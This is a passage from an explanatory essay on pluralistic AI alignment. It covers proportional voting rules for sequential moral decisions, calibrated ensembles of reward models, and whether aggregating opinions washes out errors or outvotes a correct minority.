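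Even with two comparisons per person, someone has to choose where zero lies on the scale. If the second half's scores all rose by 10, the products would be 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, and the other reply would win. Linear scores have a built-in zero, because an option with none of the features scores zero for everyone. This zero seems natural for a car's decision, where it means that nobody survives, but it means little for a chatbot's reply, which is described by thousands of numbers. Asking people whether an action is at least tolerable could supply a more meaningful zero, if both camps set the same standard for "tolerable".

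### Taking turns over many decisions

Rules that only count who approves each option do not need to compare scores. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies a series of decisions in which each voter approves some of the options. If 51% of voters always agree, choosing the most popular option each time gives them every decision. A proportional rule guarantees, roughly, that if a group with 30% of the voters always has an option they all approve, the group will approve of at least 30% of the decisions. A stronger version guarantees half as many decisions to a group of the same size that agrees only half of the time.

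Nobody has to define the groups in advance, so the guarantee also protects a moral minority that is spread evenly across countries and ages.

One such rule, Sequential Phragmén, gives every voter virtual money at the same rate, and each decision costs one unit. An option wins as soon as its supporters together have enough to pay for it, and only they pay. If seven voters favour the child and three favour the elderly person, the seven can pay first in the first two dilemmas, while the three save enough to pay first in the third. Over ten plain dilemmas, the elderly person lives in the third, the sixth and either the ninth or the tenth.

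Sequential Phragmén can decide each dilemma as it arises. The Method of Equal Shares gives everyone a fixed budget at the start, so the number of decisions must be known in advance. Proportional Approval Voting gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but it can't be used in a car because every dilemma must be known in advance. Sequential Phragmén's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a decision counts towards a group's share if even one member approves of it.

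Chandak and colleagues tried these rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted a separate model to each of 197 countries and used it to cast that country's vote. For comparison, they trained a combined model on 100 answers from each country. They then generated 100 decisions with 100 options each, selecting options on which the countries disagreed. Each country's vote approved only its predicted favourite.

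The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84% of the decisions, so giving every country the same number of answers had produced something close to plurality voting, not a proportional merging of their views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries and did better for those at the 25th percentile of satisfaction.

This experiment treated countries as the voters, so it provides no evidence about dissenters within a country. The researchers also chose options that would divide the countries, because random options usually produced very similar votes. So the choice of rule may matter much less for most dilemmas.

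Proportionality need not lower average satisfaction much. Using ballots from elections in California and Colorado, Chandak and colleagues found that Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option on each issue, while keeping average satisfaction almost as high.

Taking turns makes sense for hiring or for choosing charities, where a group that loses this year can win next year. It is harder to accept for self-driving cars, where a child could die because of what other cars did in earlier accidents. The basic rules also count all decisions equally, so a minority could get its share in trivial cases and lose the ones it cares about most. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance, though someone would have to set the weights. They also note that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under any proportional rule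 of this kind, and that whoever sets the order of the decisions may be able to influence the results.

### Keeping several reward models

A designer can also postpone the choice of rule by storing the disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose an ensemble, a set of reward models with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two replies, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of annotators who do. The measure of error is:

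average of (share of the ensemble that prefers the first reply − share of annotators who prefer it)²

For the 70/30 population, two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are enough. Real populations are more complicated, and the researchers prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt. But an approximate one can be small, because the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1 / error. For example, an ensemble that copies the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators would have an expected error of at most 0.01, so its shares would typically be within ten percentage points of the true ones. In practice, the researchers add models one at a time and train each new model on the disagreement the earlier ones leave unexplained. They report that the resulting ensembles matched annotators better than the best possible single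 reward model.

The method doesn't need a record of who gave which answer, so it can't recover the real types of people. A model in the ensemble may combine one group's views on euthanasia with another group's views on lying. The method can also miss small groups. If 10% of people always oppose a united 90%, an ensemble that leaves them out still has an error of at most 0.01.

A further theorem allows a designer to remove outliers, meaning models that disagree with annotators several times as often as the best single model does. This is supposed to keep out views that most people would strongly reject, with little loss of calibration. But it could also remove the model of a 10% minority facing a united majority, even if the two groups differed on only one issue. On that issue, the minority's model disagrees with 90% of annotators and the majority's with 10%, a ratio of nine, so a cutoff of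 five would remove the minority's model.

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use an ensemble. A chatbot can show replies from all the models, merge them into one statement, pick the model that suits the user, or draw a model at random according to the weights. The first three work well for advice about euthanasia, but only the random draw can decide which way a car should swerve. It works much like following a randomly chosen person. However, a random draw is a poor way to enforce a refusal. If models with 70% of the weight would answer a dangerous question, a user who asks three times has a 97% chance of getting an answer.

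### Washing out errors, or outvoting people who are right

These rules differ partly because their designers see disagreement differently. If disagreement comes from mistakes, combining many judgments should help. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues suggested in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that a system built on many people's views might be morally better than any one of those people, because individual errors could cancel out.

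If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a moral question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Even someone who doubts that moral questions have right answers can accept part of this argument, since people misread dilemmas and give answers they later take back.

But if a shared prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the same majority is right only about 2% of the time. People often share moral errors because they learn their morals from the same families, schools and laws. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority in many countries. A system that averaged opinion there would have treated their view as noise, and more data would have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

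Protecting minorities doesn't solve this problem either. Random selection, max-min training and proportional rules would have given the opponents of slavery some influence, but they would do the same for a minority that wanted to bring slavery back. All three depend only on what people prefer, not on their reasons. They are easiest to justify when both sides have a reasonable claim and the question is how to treat them fairly. When one side is wrong, giving it a fair share of the decisions means that some of those decisions will be wrong.

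Discussion can bring in the reasons that these rules leave out. Feffer and Heidari cite work by Hélène Landemore, Scott Page and others, who argue that deliberation combined with voting can produce better results than voting alone. Deliberation can correct factual mistakes, let a person explain that they reject the question, and turn up options that nobody had listed, such as the third manoeuvre. For a car, this has to happen before the accident, while people are deciding which rule to install. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes AI tools that help large groups find positions they share.

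Deliberation can also fail minorities. People who are outnumbered may give in to social pressure without changing their minds. A randomly drawn group of ten also has a 60% chance of including nobody from a 5% minority. Organisers could deliberately invite dissenters, but if the dissenters share no outward trait, the organisers would first have to identify them by their answers.
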